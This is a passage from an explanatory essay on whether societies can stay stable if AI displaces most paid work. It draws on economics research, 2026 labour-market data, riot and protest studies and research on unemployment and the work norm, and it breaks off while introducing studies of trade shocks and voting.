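# Social stability when most people no longer earn their living by work

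## What work does in a society besides producing goods

In modern societies, most working-age adults live on their own earnings or those of someone in their household. With artificial intelligence, machines might come to do most productive work more cheaply than people can, and a large part of the population would then have to live on something other than wages. Whether a society can get through this transition without breaking down depends partly on what work did for it besides producing goods.

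### What comes with a wage

Paid work distributes income. Nearly everyone has some labour to sell, so the money firms take in reaches nearly everyone, though in very unequal amounts. Capital is more concentrated, because a person can accumulate it without limit and leave it to their children. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, illustrate the difference with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 when everyone has the same to 1 when one person has everything. In the United States, it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and above 0.9 for holdings of public stock.

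A job also gives people status and fills their days. It provides a title that strangers understand, colleagues, and a reason to get up at a certain hour. The social psychologist Marie Jahoda called such benefits the latent functions of work. Economists use the term amenities for what workers value in a job besides pay. Korinek and Juelfs (2022), in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, list identity, meaning and structure among them. They add that some benefits of work, such as social connections and political stability, may go to people other than the worker, and that workers may not realise how much they gain from the structure until they lose it.

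Work also gives people leverage that does not depend on anyone's goodwill, because others need their labour and cannot easily get it elsewhere. When train drivers strike, the trains stop. A government that needs people to staff its offices, factories and barracks has a reason to keep them tolerably content.

Finally, wages supply much of the income and spending that a state can tax. Employers withhold income tax and social security contributions from workers' pay, and the state taxes part of the rest when workers spend it. Korinek and Juelfs conclude that as labour's role shrinks, governments will have to tax other things, including land.

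A monthly payment from the state could replace the income people get from work. It would not by itself give anyone status, companionship or bargaining power, and the state would have to fund it just as its tax revenue from wages was falling.

### Stability and a few other terms

The labour share is the fraction of national income that goes to people for their work; the rest goes to owners of capital. In rich countries it is usually between half and two-thirds. A transfer is a payment from the state or a public fund that the recipient does not have to work for. Displacement is the loss of a job, or of the chance to get one, because a machine now does the work. Including lost chances is important here because counts of layoffs leave out graduates whom no firm hires.

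When many people lose out, unrest or backlash may follow. Unrest covers riots, mass protest, political strikes, political violence and attempts to overthrow a government. Backlash is when voters turn against governing parties, institutions or a technology within legal politics. A country can have a lot of backlash and hardly any unrest.

Stability here means that a society keeps settling its conflicts by its own rules and without large-scale violence. This is a narrower question than what makes a society good, because an unjust society can be stable. Russian serfdom was unjust, yet it lasted more than two centuries after the law code of 1649 fixed it in place. A society in which a few owners held all the machines and paid everyone else just enough to keep them quiet might also last. A fair reform, meanwhile, can cause disorder when it takes something away from people who are able to fight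 back.

### Three cases

How much of this is at stake depends on how far machines replace people. Growiec and colleagues distinguish an economy in which AI remains a tool, one in which it fully automates a fraction of the essential tasks, and one in which it automates all of them. They treat the total cognitive work in an economy, S, as a blend of human work, H, and AI:

S = (βH^ω + (1 − β)AI^ω)^(1/ω)

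The weight β reflects how much human work counts. The exponent ω reflects how well AI can stand in for people: below zero each needs the other, and above zero AI can do the work alone. If pay roughly follows contribution, then people receive this share of the income from cognitive work:

1 / (1 + ((1 − β)/β) × (AI/H)^ω)

Suppose that the two weights are equal, and that the amount of AI grows from equal to the amount of human work to a hundred times as much. If ω is −0.5, people's share of income rises from 50% to 91%, because human work is still necessary and has become scarce relative to AI. If ω is +0.5, people are no longer necessary, and their share falls to 9%.

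In the tool case they do. Jobs change, some disappear, and wages go on doing what they do now.

When displacement is uneven, AI does some essential tasks alone, while others still require a person. Because tasks are grouped into occupations, the loss falls on particular people. Some still work, perhaps for more money than before, while others cannot find work that pays enough to live on.

Under near-complete displacement, hardly anyone can live by selling labour. In Korinek and Juelfs's account, a person can earn no more for doing a job than it would cost to have a machine do it. As machines get cheaper, that limit falls and workers move to jobs that are harder to automate, as they have done for centuries. Korinek and Juelfs define labour as economically redundant when the machines that replace it cost less than keeping a human alive. Some people might still work for pleasure, or in what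 Korinek and Juelfs call nostalgic jobs, which exist because the customer wants a human.

The uneven case may be the most dangerous of the three, although it sounds milder than the last. Korinek and Juelfs point out that if machines made labour redundant, the economy would produce so much that sharing it out should in principle be easy. Nearly everyone would also need the same help. Under uneven displacement there would be less to share. Most voters would still work and hold to the work norm, the belief that an able adult ought to earn a living, but they would have to pay for a minority without jobs. People in that minority would see former colleagues who had kept their jobs. They would also have little leverage, because they could not disrupt production by striking.

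This ranking is a conjecture, since no country has gone through near-complete displacement. That case has its own danger, because once the owners of the machines need nobody's labour, the whole population loses its leverage, not just part of it. But unless displacement comes very suddenly, a society has to pass through uneven displacement first, and it could stay there for decades.

### The labour market at the end of 2026

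The best evidence for the United States comes from payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed a fixed set of firms that use the payroll company ADP, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month, through June 2026. They sorted occupations into fifths by exposure to AI, roughly how much of an occupation's work a language model could take over or speed up. Total employment at these firms had risen by about 6% since November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. In the most exposed fifth it had grown more slowly, by about 4%, but this is far from mass displacement.

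Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed group was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace (89 instead of 110, from a starting level of 100). A year earlier, the shortfall was 15%. It arose mainly because firms hired fewer young people, and the declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them do the tasks. Experienced workers in the same occupations showed no comparable gap.

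Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused this. The gap shrinks when they account for education, part of it began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller one. But it has kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when they leave out technology firms and computer occupations. Entry-level hiring in exposed occupations seems to have weakened relative to the rest, and AI seems to be a leading possible cause, though several other contributing causes have not been ruled out.

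French data support the same conclusion. In *Generative AI*, a post for the Banque de France dated October 2026, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in the occupations where AI can most easily perform or assist with the tasks. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* put the loss at 75,000 permanent contracts a year. But contract terminations also fell, and firms that reported intensive use of AI did not differ significantly from others in total employment.

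Canadian data are a reason not to read too much into such figures. Economists at Statistics Canada compared the six months before November 2022 with the six months before August 2026 and found "no broad evidence" that AI had substantially cut hiring or raised job separations. Contrary to the expected pattern, the hiring rate for workers under 30 fell more in jobs with low exposure to AI, from 4% to 3.3%, than in jobs where AI could more readily replace people, from 3.2% to 3%, according to CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026). Tahsin Mehdi, who co-wrote the study, mentioned tariffs, swings in immigration and over-hiring during the pandemic as competing explanations. Economists at the Bank of Canada, who looked at unemployed people instead, found that getting work had become relatively harder in highly exposed occupations, but they measured the change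 from 2019, three years before ChatGPT.

No general wave of layoffs has arrived. US employers cited AI in 121,401 announced job cuts from January to October 2026, about a fifth of the total, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas, an outplacement firm whose figures appear in *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt* (Cameron, 2026). Only 1,265 of those cuts came in October. These are the employers' own explanations, and blaming AI may sound better to shareholders than admitting to having hired too many people. *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs analysts see damage in a few fields, including marketing, graphic design, customer service and technology. *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (Lichtenberg, 2026) covers Goldman research which found that, among people who lose such jobs,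 those aged 35 and older are hurt most, the reverse of the age pattern in hiring, and that a search for new work lasts about five weeks longer.

### What forecasters expect

In May 2025, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. That period runs until 2030, so his forecast could still prove right. But Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote in July 2026 that he saw no significant effect of AI on the US labour market. Unemployment was 4.2% in June, and it had not risen faster among workers whose tasks people often automate with Anthropic's model, Claude. McCrory did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within a year. Lichtenberg (2026) compares the two views in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's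 CEO was wrong*.

Joseph Briggs of Goldman Sachs takes a position between them. He expects AI to displace about 9% of the American workforce, or 15 million people, over a decade, as reported in The News International's *AI will cost 15m US jobs* (2026). His colleagues expect firms to hire and fire little for another year, with larger effects afterwards. The timing may depend on the business cycle. Lichtenberg's *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (2026) describes Briggs's finding that firms have historically saved their automation layoffs for downturns. In past recessions, employment in routine occupations dropped sharply and did not recover. If that pattern holds, figures showing little disruption in a growing economy are weak evidence about the effects of the next recession.

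Many economists think mass displacement will not happen, and two centuries of history support them. Machines took over weaving, ploughing and much of bookkeeping, yet employment and real wages rose over the long run. In these economists' view, people who expect otherwise are committing the lump-of-labour fallacy, the belief that an economy contains a fixed amount of work. When a machine makes something cheaper, people buy more of it or spend the savings on something else, and either way somebody has to do the new work.

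The best version of the argument concerns the tasks within a job. McCrory notes that Claude does not handle all the tasks of any occupation in the US Labor Department's classification, and that complex work still relies on people to direct the system and catch its mistakes. If AI does nine-tenths of a job, the remaining tenth becomes the bottleneck, and the worker who does it becomes far more productive. Amodei himself made this point in May 2026, before returning to his warnings in June. But if each worker produces ten times as much, employment in that occupation holds up only if customers want ten times as much. That is plausible for software but much less so for tax returns. Workers who are no longer needed have to find jobs in other occupations.

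Korinek and Juelfs accept the history but question how far it applies. They argue that human labour remained essential to production throughout because there was always some other task that machines could not do, and displaced workers moved to it. They cite the economist Wassily Leontief, who expected machines to displace human labour as tractors had displaced farm horses. The theory of comparative advantage implies that people would still have something useful to do even if machines were better at everything, but it does not guarantee that they would earn enough to live on.

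So the disagreement is about whether some tasks will still require people, and whether there will be enough of those tasks to employ the people who lose other work. The figures for 2026 cannot settle this, because they come from an economy in which such tasks are still plentiful. Politics may also limit the use of AI before it becomes clear which tasks still require people. In scenarios that Cameron summarises, Era Dabla-Norris and Anton Korinek contrast runaway displacement with a future in which regulation and public scepticism slow the spread of AI enough to keep its effects on employment manageable.

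## How lost livelihoods turn into riots and protest

People who lose their livelihoods do not usually riot. Before they do, they have to see the loss as an injustice, and they need time to act and little to lose by acting. Somebody also has to bring them together, and some event has to set them off. After that, much depends on whether the state gives way, cracks down or waits.

### From loss to grievance

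How bad a loss feels depends on what people compare it with. Relative deprivation is people's sense that they have less than they expected or less than similar people have. The idea goes back to the sociologist Samuel Stouffer, who surveyed American soldiers during the Second World War. Military policemen, who were seldom promoted, were more content with the promotion system than airmen, who were promoted often. An airman still waiting for promotion could see many others who had already been promoted.

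Pettigrew, in *Samuel Stouffer and Relative Deprivation*, reports a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies) in which relative deprivation predicted a wide range of outcomes, but only when researchers measured resentment in individuals. A person can know that others earn more without resenting it, so national statistics on inequality cannot replace asking people how they feel.

The political scientist James C. Davies argued that revolutions are most likely when a long period of improvement ends in a short, sharp reversal. People who have seen their lives improve come to expect further improvement, so when conditions worsen, a gap quickly opens between what they expect and what they have. Davies's theory combines Karl Marx's expectation that revolutions would come when misery grew with Alexis de Tocqueville's view that they came when an oppressive regime eased up and raised hopes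 it could not satisfy. It is known as the J-curve because actual living conditions, plotted over time, trace something like an upside-down J.

The evidence for this theory is thin. Davies thought it explained the riots in Black neighbourhoods of American cities in the 1960s. To measure satisfaction, he divided average family income by average years of schooling, and compared the result for non-white families with the result for the whole population. Miller, Bolce and Halligan (1977), in *The J-Curve Theory and the Black Urban Riots*, pointed out that this index turned down too early, so the unrest should have peaked in the mid-1950s. If the theory is right, it might apply to AI, because someone who has spent years and a lot of money on a degree, in a country where degrees have paid off for decades, could fall further short of their expectations than someone who never expected much.

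Miller and colleagues then rebuilt the index from election surveys of individuals between 1956 and 1968, and the curve disappeared. In four of the seven survey years, Black respondents had slightly more income per year of schooling than white respondents, because people with little schooling get more income for each year of it and Black Americans had less schooling on average. Miller and colleagues concluded that the index had never measured frustration. Their result discredits Davies's evidence more than his idea, because he had not asked anyone what they expected or how they felt about what they got.

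### From grievance to action

Many people with a grievance never act on it. *Toward an integrative social identity model of collective action* (van Zomeren et al., 2008) describes three influences on collective action that research has concentrated on: a sense of injustice, a belief that acting together can achieve something, and a shared identity. Losing a job may well strengthen the sense of injustice but weaken the other two. Someone without a job cannot strike, has no workplace to organise in, and may have little in common with others who are out of work.

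Unemployed people have free time and no job to lose if they are arrested, which is the usual reason for expecting unrest from them. Free time can also lead to withdrawal, as it did in Marienthal, an Austrian village where most people became resigned after the factory closed around 1930. Organisers can affect the outcome, because a riot can start with little organisation but a lasting campaign needs people who keep lists of supporters, raise money and negotiate.

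The event that triggers unrest may be minor. Kuran (1989) explains why in *Sparks and prairie fires*. People who dislike their government tend to hide it as long as the opposition looks weak. If a small event makes the opposition look a little larger, a few of them come forward, which makes the opposition look larger still. A government that had seemed unshakeable can then lose its support very fast.

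### A riot of 100 people and a riot of one

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter worked out how the spread of a riot depends on the exact make-up of the crowd. In his model, each person has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. Radicals have low thresholds, while people who are cautious or have a lot to lose from an arrest have high ones.

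In a hypothetical crowd of 100 people in a square, each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before they join. One person has a threshold of 0, another 1, another 2, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. That is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join, and those two are enough for the person with threshold 2. This continues until all 100 people are rioting.

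If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the average threshold in the crowd rises only from 49.5 to 49.51. The first person still breaks the window, but nobody joins in, because everyone else needs to see at least two people rioting first.

In general, let F(x) be the share of the crowd whose threshold is x or lower, and r(t) the share rioting at time t. Then

r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

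and the riot stops growing when F(r) = r. Granovetter showed that the outcome can also jump when thresholds follow a bell curve. With an average threshold of 25 in a crowd of 100, a wider spread of thresholds at first makes little difference, and the number of rioters creeps up to about six. When the standard deviation passes roughly 12.2, it leaps to nearly 100.

Chance also affects whether a riot spreads. Suppose that every threshold from 0% to 99% is equally common in a city, and that crowds of 100 form at random. About 37% of crowds will have nobody with a threshold of 0%, so no one riots. Another 14% will have exactly one such person and nobody with a threshold of 1%, so only one person riots. Just over half of all crowds therefore produce at most one rioter, while others drawn from the same population, with the same grievances, produce much larger riots.

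This model leaves out the fact that people are erratic. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, replaced the fixed thresholds with probabilities. A person with threshold T, when L per cent of the crowd is rioting, takes part with probability

1 / (1 + e^(m(T − L)))

where a smaller m means more erratic behaviour. With m at 0.2, people depart from their thresholds only about 3% of the time on average. Yet in the crowd that stalled at one rioter, each of the two people with threshold 2 now has a 45% chance of joining in the next round, so the riot has a good chance of getting past the gap. Macy and Evtushenko found that a little randomness in individuals made crowds more predictable. It could also start a riot in a crowd with no instigator, especially a large one. They still agree with Granovetter that a riot can stall for reasons that have little to do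 with how angry people are on average.

So a forecaster can hope to identify the places at higher risk, but can hardly predict which of them will have a riot, or when. A quiet year is also weak evidence that people are content. This is consistent with research on American cities in the 1960s, which found that, apart from region, only the size of a city's Black population did much to predict its number of riots. Granovetter suggests that cities with larger Black populations had more incidents that could grow into riots. If each incident has a one in ten chance of becoming a large riot, a city with one incident has a 90% chance of avoiding a large riot, and a city with ten has a 35% chance. By the same logic, police who provoke fewer confrontations can lower the risk of a riot even if people remain just as angry.

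### Threshing machines and the Swing riots

The best evidence that machines can cause unrest comes from the Swing riots in the English countryside. They broke out in Kent in August 1830, and by 1832 there had been more than 3,000 incidents of arson, looting, machine-breaking and attacks on the authorities across 45 counties. The riots are named after "Captain Swing", the name rioters signed on threatening letters.

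Threshing means beating the grain out of the harvested crop. Labourers did it by hand in winter, when farms had little other work for them, and it provided up to half of their winter income. With a horse-driven machine, one worker could do the work of five. Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, found that winter unemployment was about two percentage points higher in places with the machines than in places without them, while summer unemployment was the same in both.

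Agricultural surveys and farm advertisements in 60 regional newspapers show where threshing machines were located. A comparison with records of riots in 9,674 parishes put the probability of a riot at 13.6% in parishes with no known machine and 26.1% in those with at least one.

A doubling of the risk does not prove that the machines caused the riots, because farmers may have avoided buying machines where they feared trouble, or something else about a parish may have encouraged both machines and riots. Caprettini and Voth therefore used soil type as an instrument, something that influences how many machines a parish had but has no other connection with rioting. Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat, which was hard to grow on Britain's heavy clay. Parishes with heavy soil had fewer machines and fewer riots. Before 1830, when there were few machines to break, these parishes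 had been no calmer than others.

Parishes with only heavy soil had 0.034 fewer recorded threshing machines and 0.218 fewer riots than parishes with none. If soil affected riots only through machines, each machine caused about 6.4 riots (0.218 / 0.034). That is hard to believe, because the average parish had only 0.3 riots. Most machines probably went unrecorded. Rioters attacked threshers in 320 parishes, but newspapers had carried advertisements mentioning a thresher in only 36 of them. If about one machine in nine was recorded, the effect would be nearer 0.7 riots per machine. This rough correction suggests that the direction of the result is more reliable than its size.

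The soil comparison also depends on wheat-growing parishes having had no other reason to be more prone to riots. Nobody can rule out such a reason completely, but parishes with heavy and light soil were similar in population density, in the share of people working in agriculture and, where figures exist, in spending on poor relief.

The association between machines and riots was only a third as strong in the half of parishes nearest to a manufacturing centre as in the more distant half. Labourers near a centre could leave for a factory job instead of fighting for the old one. The association was stronger where landowners had enclosed much of the common land, on which labourers had often kept a cow or some sheep. Without the commons, a labourer who lost his winter wages had no other means of support. Both findings are plain correlations, since the soil method was too weak to use on parts of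 the sample, and Caprettini and Voth call them suggestive.

Historians also point to the Poor Laws, an early form of welfare that came under growing strain in these years. Anger about poor relief may well have helped drive the riots, but Caprettini and Voth lacked the data to test this. A bad harvest and news of revolutions in France and Belgium also contributed. Parishes closer to the first riots had more trouble, as one would expect if people join when they see others rioting. The government eventually sent in the army, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences.

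The threshing machine was unusually harmful to the workers it affected. It took away the main winter earnings of the largest group of workers in most English counties and gave them no better-paid work, since horses, women and boys ran the machines. Caprettini and Voth contrast this with later changes, such as the gradual disappearance of telephone operators, and note that unrest over technological unemployment has been rare. Even in 1830, nearly three-quarters of the parishes with a recorded machine had no riot.

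The finding about factory jobs may be the most important one for AI. Most displaced office workers will probably take other work if they can find it nearby. But if AI made many occupations shrink at the same time, they might have no alternative like the jobs in factory towns.

### When the state cuts spending

If most people lived on state payments instead of wages, they would be exposed to every budget cut. In *Austerity and anarchy* (2020), Ponticelli and Voth studied how people in 24 European countries reacted to such cuts from 1919 to 2008. They used New York Times reports to count demonstrations, riots, general strikes, political assassinations and attempted revolutions.

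| Change in government spending | Average incidents per country and year |
|---|---|
| Increase | under 1.4 |
| Cut of more than 3% of GDP | 2.7 |
| Cut of 5% of GDP or more | about 4 |

Small cuts made no difference, and tax increases had little effect.

The pattern remained when Ponticelli and Voth took economic growth into account. This check was needed because recessions could produce the same pattern, by making people angry and forcing governments to save. They also used the earlier budget decisions of neighbouring countries, which governments tend to imitate, to single out cuts that had less to do with conditions at home. By this method, a cut of 2.5% of GDP led to 1.7 more incidents per 10 million inhabitants, compared with 0.16 by the simpler method. Both methods link cuts to more incidents, but the tenfold difference leaves the size of the effect very uncertain.

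Ponticelli and Voth were able to include unemployment in their analysis from 1970 onwards. Once they accounted for spending cuts, a rise in the unemployment rate had no detectable effect on unrest. The estimate is imprecise, so unemployment may still matter. But the result makes sense if people's grievances depend on having someone to blame, because a government decides to cut a budget at a particular time, while a job can disappear without anyone having clearly decided that it should.

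The timing of protests also suggests that people respond to decisions, not only to hardship. In 1995, the French prime minister Alain Juppé presented a plan to reduce the deficit, and most of the protests came in the following weeks, before the plan could have had much effect. Civil servants and utility workers led the protests, and because they still had jobs, they could strike.

More recent data from rich countries show a similar pattern. *Austerity erodes the governments that impose it* (Heimberger and Matzner, 2026) covers 17 countries between 1980 and 2020. After spending cuts or tax increases worth 1% of GDP, anti-government demonstrations became 7.5 percentage points more likely and general strikes 7.8 points more likely. The effects faded over the medium term, and most such packages did not lead to widespread protest.

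Raising government spending does not seem to reduce unrest. In an earlier working paper, also called *Austerity and Anarchy*, Ponticelli and Voth tested increases and cuts separately across 25 countries. A cut of typical size added 0.24 incidents a year, while increases had no significant effect. Their later article does not repeat this test, so the finding deserves less weight than their main result. If it holds, generous spending in good years does not protect a government from unrest when it later makes cuts. Withdrawing a payment that citizens have come to rely on may increase unrest by more than introducing it reduced unrest.

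In the working paper, the link between cuts and unrest was weaker in countries with better democratic institutions, but in the article, which uses the newer method, the link appears only in full democracies. The article is the better guide, but its result does not mean that people in autocracies accept cuts more willingly. Their governments may ban or crush protests, or foreign newspapers may not report them. The article also found that cuts led to unrest mainly in countries with many telephones, which would make sense if unrest depends on people being able to organise. The working paper had suggested that media and telephones, if anything, weakened the link. Because these findings changed so much between versions, they are best treated as unsettled.

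Protesters often won concessions. According to the working paper, governments whose cuts had met with unrest went from cutting spending by more than 2% of GDP to raising it by more than 0.75% the following year. Where people had stayed calm, the reversal was half as large. Part of the difference may be that the governments facing unrest had made deeper cuts to begin with. Still, when a government gives way, people learn that unrest works and can use the threat of it to bargain.

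### Disappointed graduates

The labourers of 1830 had no influential allies, and the army put them down. Peter Turchin, a scientist who looks for mathematical patterns in history, argues that popular anger seldom endangers a state unless part of the educated class also turns against the state. He attributes this turn to "elite overproduction", which happens when a society produces more people who expect high positions than it has positions to offer. Those who miss out are articulate, know how institutions work, and have a reason to mobilise other discontented people.

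Turchin builds on the sociologist Jack Goldstone, who explained early modern revolutions in a similar way. In *Ages of Discord* (2016), he multiplies three quantities:

political stress = popular discontent × competition within the elite × financial distress of the state

Because he multiplies them, the total stays low as long as any one of them is close to zero.

AI could raise the middle term even if the number of graduates doesn't grow. Suppose 100 people compete for 80 good positions and 20 miss out. If AI removes a tenth of the positions, 72 are left and 28 people miss out, which is 40% more. The American payroll data on young workers suggest that something like this may have begun.

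In 2010, Turchin predicted that instability in the United States and western Europe would grow and peak around 2020. The protests of 2020 and the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021 fit his forecast, but one success with a window of several years is weak evidence. American history since independence contains only about two of the long cycles he describes, and researchers can measure surplus elites by law degrees, tuition fees, large fortunes and much else, switching measures until the curves match. Miller and colleagues' objection to Davies applies here too, because the number of law graduates does not measure how many are resentful.

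Some cases fit the theory poorly. Students rebelled in France and the United States in the late 1960s, when graduates had little trouble finding good jobs. Turchin accounts for the unrest around 1970 with a second, shorter cycle of about fifty years, which makes the theory harder to refute. South Korea has one of the highest shares of graduates in the world, and many of them struggle to find suitable work, but political violence there is rare. Statistical studies mostly find that countries with more education have fewer civil wars.

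Disappointed graduates are good at organising, so a movement that includes them is likely to last longer and be harder to ignore. Whether they join one depends on what else they can do. A 23-year-old who cannot get a first job as a programmer may train for something else, live with their parents for a while or emigrate. They would have more reason to turn to politics if AI took away those alternatives too.

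### The protests of 2026

People protested against AI in 2026, but in small numbers. In September, about two dozen gathered outside a technology conference in San Francisco (Torrez, 2026, *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*). A rally on November 21 by PauseAI, which wants a moratorium on advanced AI systems, drew around 1,000. On December 5, hundreds marched through central London behind giant heads of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg (Mills, 2026, *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*). The environmental group Extinction Rebellion organised the march with a group called Pull the Plug UK.

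Protesters have also targeted data centres. In early November, activists protested in London, Amsterdam, Vienna, Berlin and other cities, and some occupied a Microsoft construction site in Amsterdam. *Activists Across Europe Challenge Data Center Rush* (Turki, 2026) describes this as the first action of its kind across Europe. The groups had little in common except their demand for a moratorium on new large data centres, according to *Taking on AI, capitalism and ecological harm* (Turki, 2026).

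Jobs were one of several motives for protests against AI. The organisers of Down With Data Centers, a campaign planning protests around the world for January 23 and 24, 2027, include tech workers and union members. They accuse technology companies of building systems to "destroy millions of jobs", of enabling surveillance, autonomous weapons and disinformation, and of harming the climate and water supplies. In the United States, Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* called on people to walk out on October 20. Its partners included a nurses' union and climate, consumer and women's groups, and one of the statements it published was about the danger that AI could kill everyone. American voters could also express their discontent in the November midterm elections.

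These campaigns seem to have grown mostly out of environmental activism and worries about AI safety rather than layoffs, which is unsurprising while displacement remains limited. Their size is therefore weak evidence of how displaced workers would behave.

Data centres give opponents of AI a physical place to protest, which they would otherwise lack. A labourer in 1830 could walk to the barn that housed the threshing machine that had cost him his winter wages. An accountant who loses work to a language model has no such machine nearby, and most people who live next to a data centre don't hold the jobs it threatens. Somebody would have to organise the two groups for them to act together.

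## Lost status and political backlash

Displaced workers who never riot can still vote. Voting takes little effort and needs no organiser, so political backlash is likely to come earlier than unrest and involve far more people. Workers hurt by imports or robots have often turned to the populist right, meaning parties that claim to defend ordinary people against a corrupt elite and usually want less immigration. This is puzzling, because people who have lost income would seem to gain more from parties that promise redistribution. One possible explanation is that these workers also lost status, which redistribution does not restore.

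### Rank and the work norm

Status is a person's standing in the eyes of others. It is partly a rank, and nobody can rise in a ranking unless somebody else falls, so a person can get richer and still lose status. Suppose five neighbours earn 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 thousand euros a year. A machine takes over the job of the neighbour earning 40,000, who now gets a transfer of 44,000 a year, while the other four incomes grow by half. He has 10% more money but has dropped from third place to fourth. If the neighbours rank one another by occupation, he may well come last, and a larger transfer would not change his rank.

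Another part of status works like a pass mark. The work norm requires able adults to earn a living, and in principle everyone can pass. Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb (2021), in *Happiness, Work, and Identity*, describe what happens to people who fail, using a formula that goes back to the economists George Akerlof and Rachel Kranton:

U = V + I

V is the ordinary economic part of well-being, from things like consumption and free time. Identity utility, I, is the satisfaction people get from living up to the norms of the group they see themselves as part of. For people of working age, those norms include having a job and supporting oneself. A transfer restores some of the V a displaced worker has lost, but it may lower I further, because accepting it shows that the recipient is not self-supporting.

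If this is right, joblessness should hurt more where the norm is stronger, and several studies in the review suggest that it does. In Switzerland, the gap in life satisfaction between people with and without jobs was larger where more voters had backed cuts to unemployment benefits in a referendum. Joblessness also seems to do more harm to Protestants and to people in Protestant regions. One study separated unemployment from dependence on welfare and found a norm effect only for welfare. Recipients were less satisfied in regions where fewer people lived on benefits.

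In a survey of more than 1,000 people in Germany, unemployed people rated their satisfaction with life at 4.4 out of 10, compared with 7.1 for people with jobs. Yet when both groups went through the previous day activity by activity, their average mood was about the same, partly because the people with jobs had spent much of the day at work, which few of them enjoyed. So unemployed people seem to suffer mainly when they judge their lives as a whole. This fits a loss of identity, but it also fits worry about future income.

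### Retiring from unemployment

Isolating the effect of the norm that people should work requires an event that changes what others expect of a person and nothing else. Retirement comes close for the long-term unemployed, because they remain without a job but others no longer expect them to have one.

*Changing Identity* (Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb, 2011) studied people who went from unemployment into retirement, using a German survey that interviews the same households every year. Between 1984 and 2009, about 2,100 participants retired from a job and 696 retired after at least two years of unemployment. On a scale from 0 to 10, the unemployed group's average life satisfaction rose from 6.1 to 6.5 in the year they retired. The average for those who retired from a job stayed at 7.2, although their daily lives changed far more. The change of label from unemployed to retired thus closed about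 a third of the gap between the groups.

The unemployed group's income rose by 6.2% on average, so Hetschko and colleagues adjusted for changes in income, health and family circumstances. Unemployed men still gained 0.41 points more in life satisfaction than comparable men who retired from a job. By comparison, marriage raises life satisfaction by only about 0.2 points, according to *How retiring makes unemployed happier*, a VoxEU summary by the same economists. Women with no earlier spell of unemployment gained almost nothing, perhaps because some of them already saw themselves as homemakers and so had not been failing to meet any norm.

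The main result also holds outside Germany. Ponomarenko, Leist and Chauvel (2019), in *Increases in wellbeing in the transition to retirement for the unemployed*, followed 2,163 people in 12 European countries who retired between two rounds of a survey. Those who had been unemployed became more satisfied and largely caught up with those who had been working. People who had been homemakers, or too ill to work, showed no significant change.

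Unlike unemployment benefit, however, a pension lasts for life and does not require the recipient to look for work. In the German data, people who had still been searching for a job gained about 0.4 points more than those who had not, though this estimate is imprecise. Some of the improvement may therefore be relief at ending a hopeless search or at having a secure income.

The studies also do not show that a government could make people happier by declaring them retired. Hetschko and colleagues included only people who said they did not intend to work again. Other research covered in their 2021 review found that people who retired against their will lost about half a point of satisfaction. The 2011 paper found no lasting harm from past unemployment, but a follow-up with data up to 2015 found that it still lowered satisfaction by about half a point in the first year of retirement. This effect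 later faded.

### If many people stop working at once

A norm depends on how many people follow it. Clark (2003), in *Unemployment as a Social Norm*, used seven years of British survey data and found that unemployed people, especially men, felt better when more people in their region or household were also unemployed. Clark, Knabe and Rätzel (2008), in *Unemployment as a social norm in Germany*, found a similar pattern for German men but not for women. The gap in satisfaction between employed and unemployed men narrows partly because high regional unemployment lowers the satisfaction of men with jobs more than that of unemployed men.

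If most people stopped working at the same time, the work norm would probably weaken, since a rule that hardly anyone can keep is difficult to enforce. If only some people stopped, those who still had jobs would go on believing in the norm and see the others break it. Chan, Bales and colleagues (2026), in *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice*, also expect work norms to persist in the short term and for as long as displacement is uneven, based on a review of research on people who live without jobs. They cite a recent American poll in which 67% of respondents said that people need jobs to have purpose and dignity.

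This is another reason to think uneven displacement is the more dangerous case. But Clark's data come from societies where most working-age adults had jobs, even in the worst-hit regions. Nobody has observed the norm of working in a country where most adults did not work, and the norm might take a generation to fade.

Deliberately weakening the norm could also discourage people from working while the economy still needs them. Clark found that the people whose well-being fell most when they lost their jobs were less likely to stay unemployed. They seem to return to work because of the same norm that makes unemployment painful. If a government told displaced workers they had done their part, it might spare them a lot of shame, but some who could have found another job might stop looking.

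### Votes after imports and robots

The best evidence on how economic losses change votes comes from Chinese imports into the United States, which grew fast after 2000 and hit some places much harder than others, depending on what local factories made. In *Importing Political Polarization?*, Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020) compared 432 congressional districts, as well as counties, in elections from 2000 to 2016. Some American industries might have been declining for other reasons, with imports merely filling the gap, so the study used only the part of import growth that reflected China's rising strength as an exporter, which also shows up in China's sales of the same goods to other rich countries.

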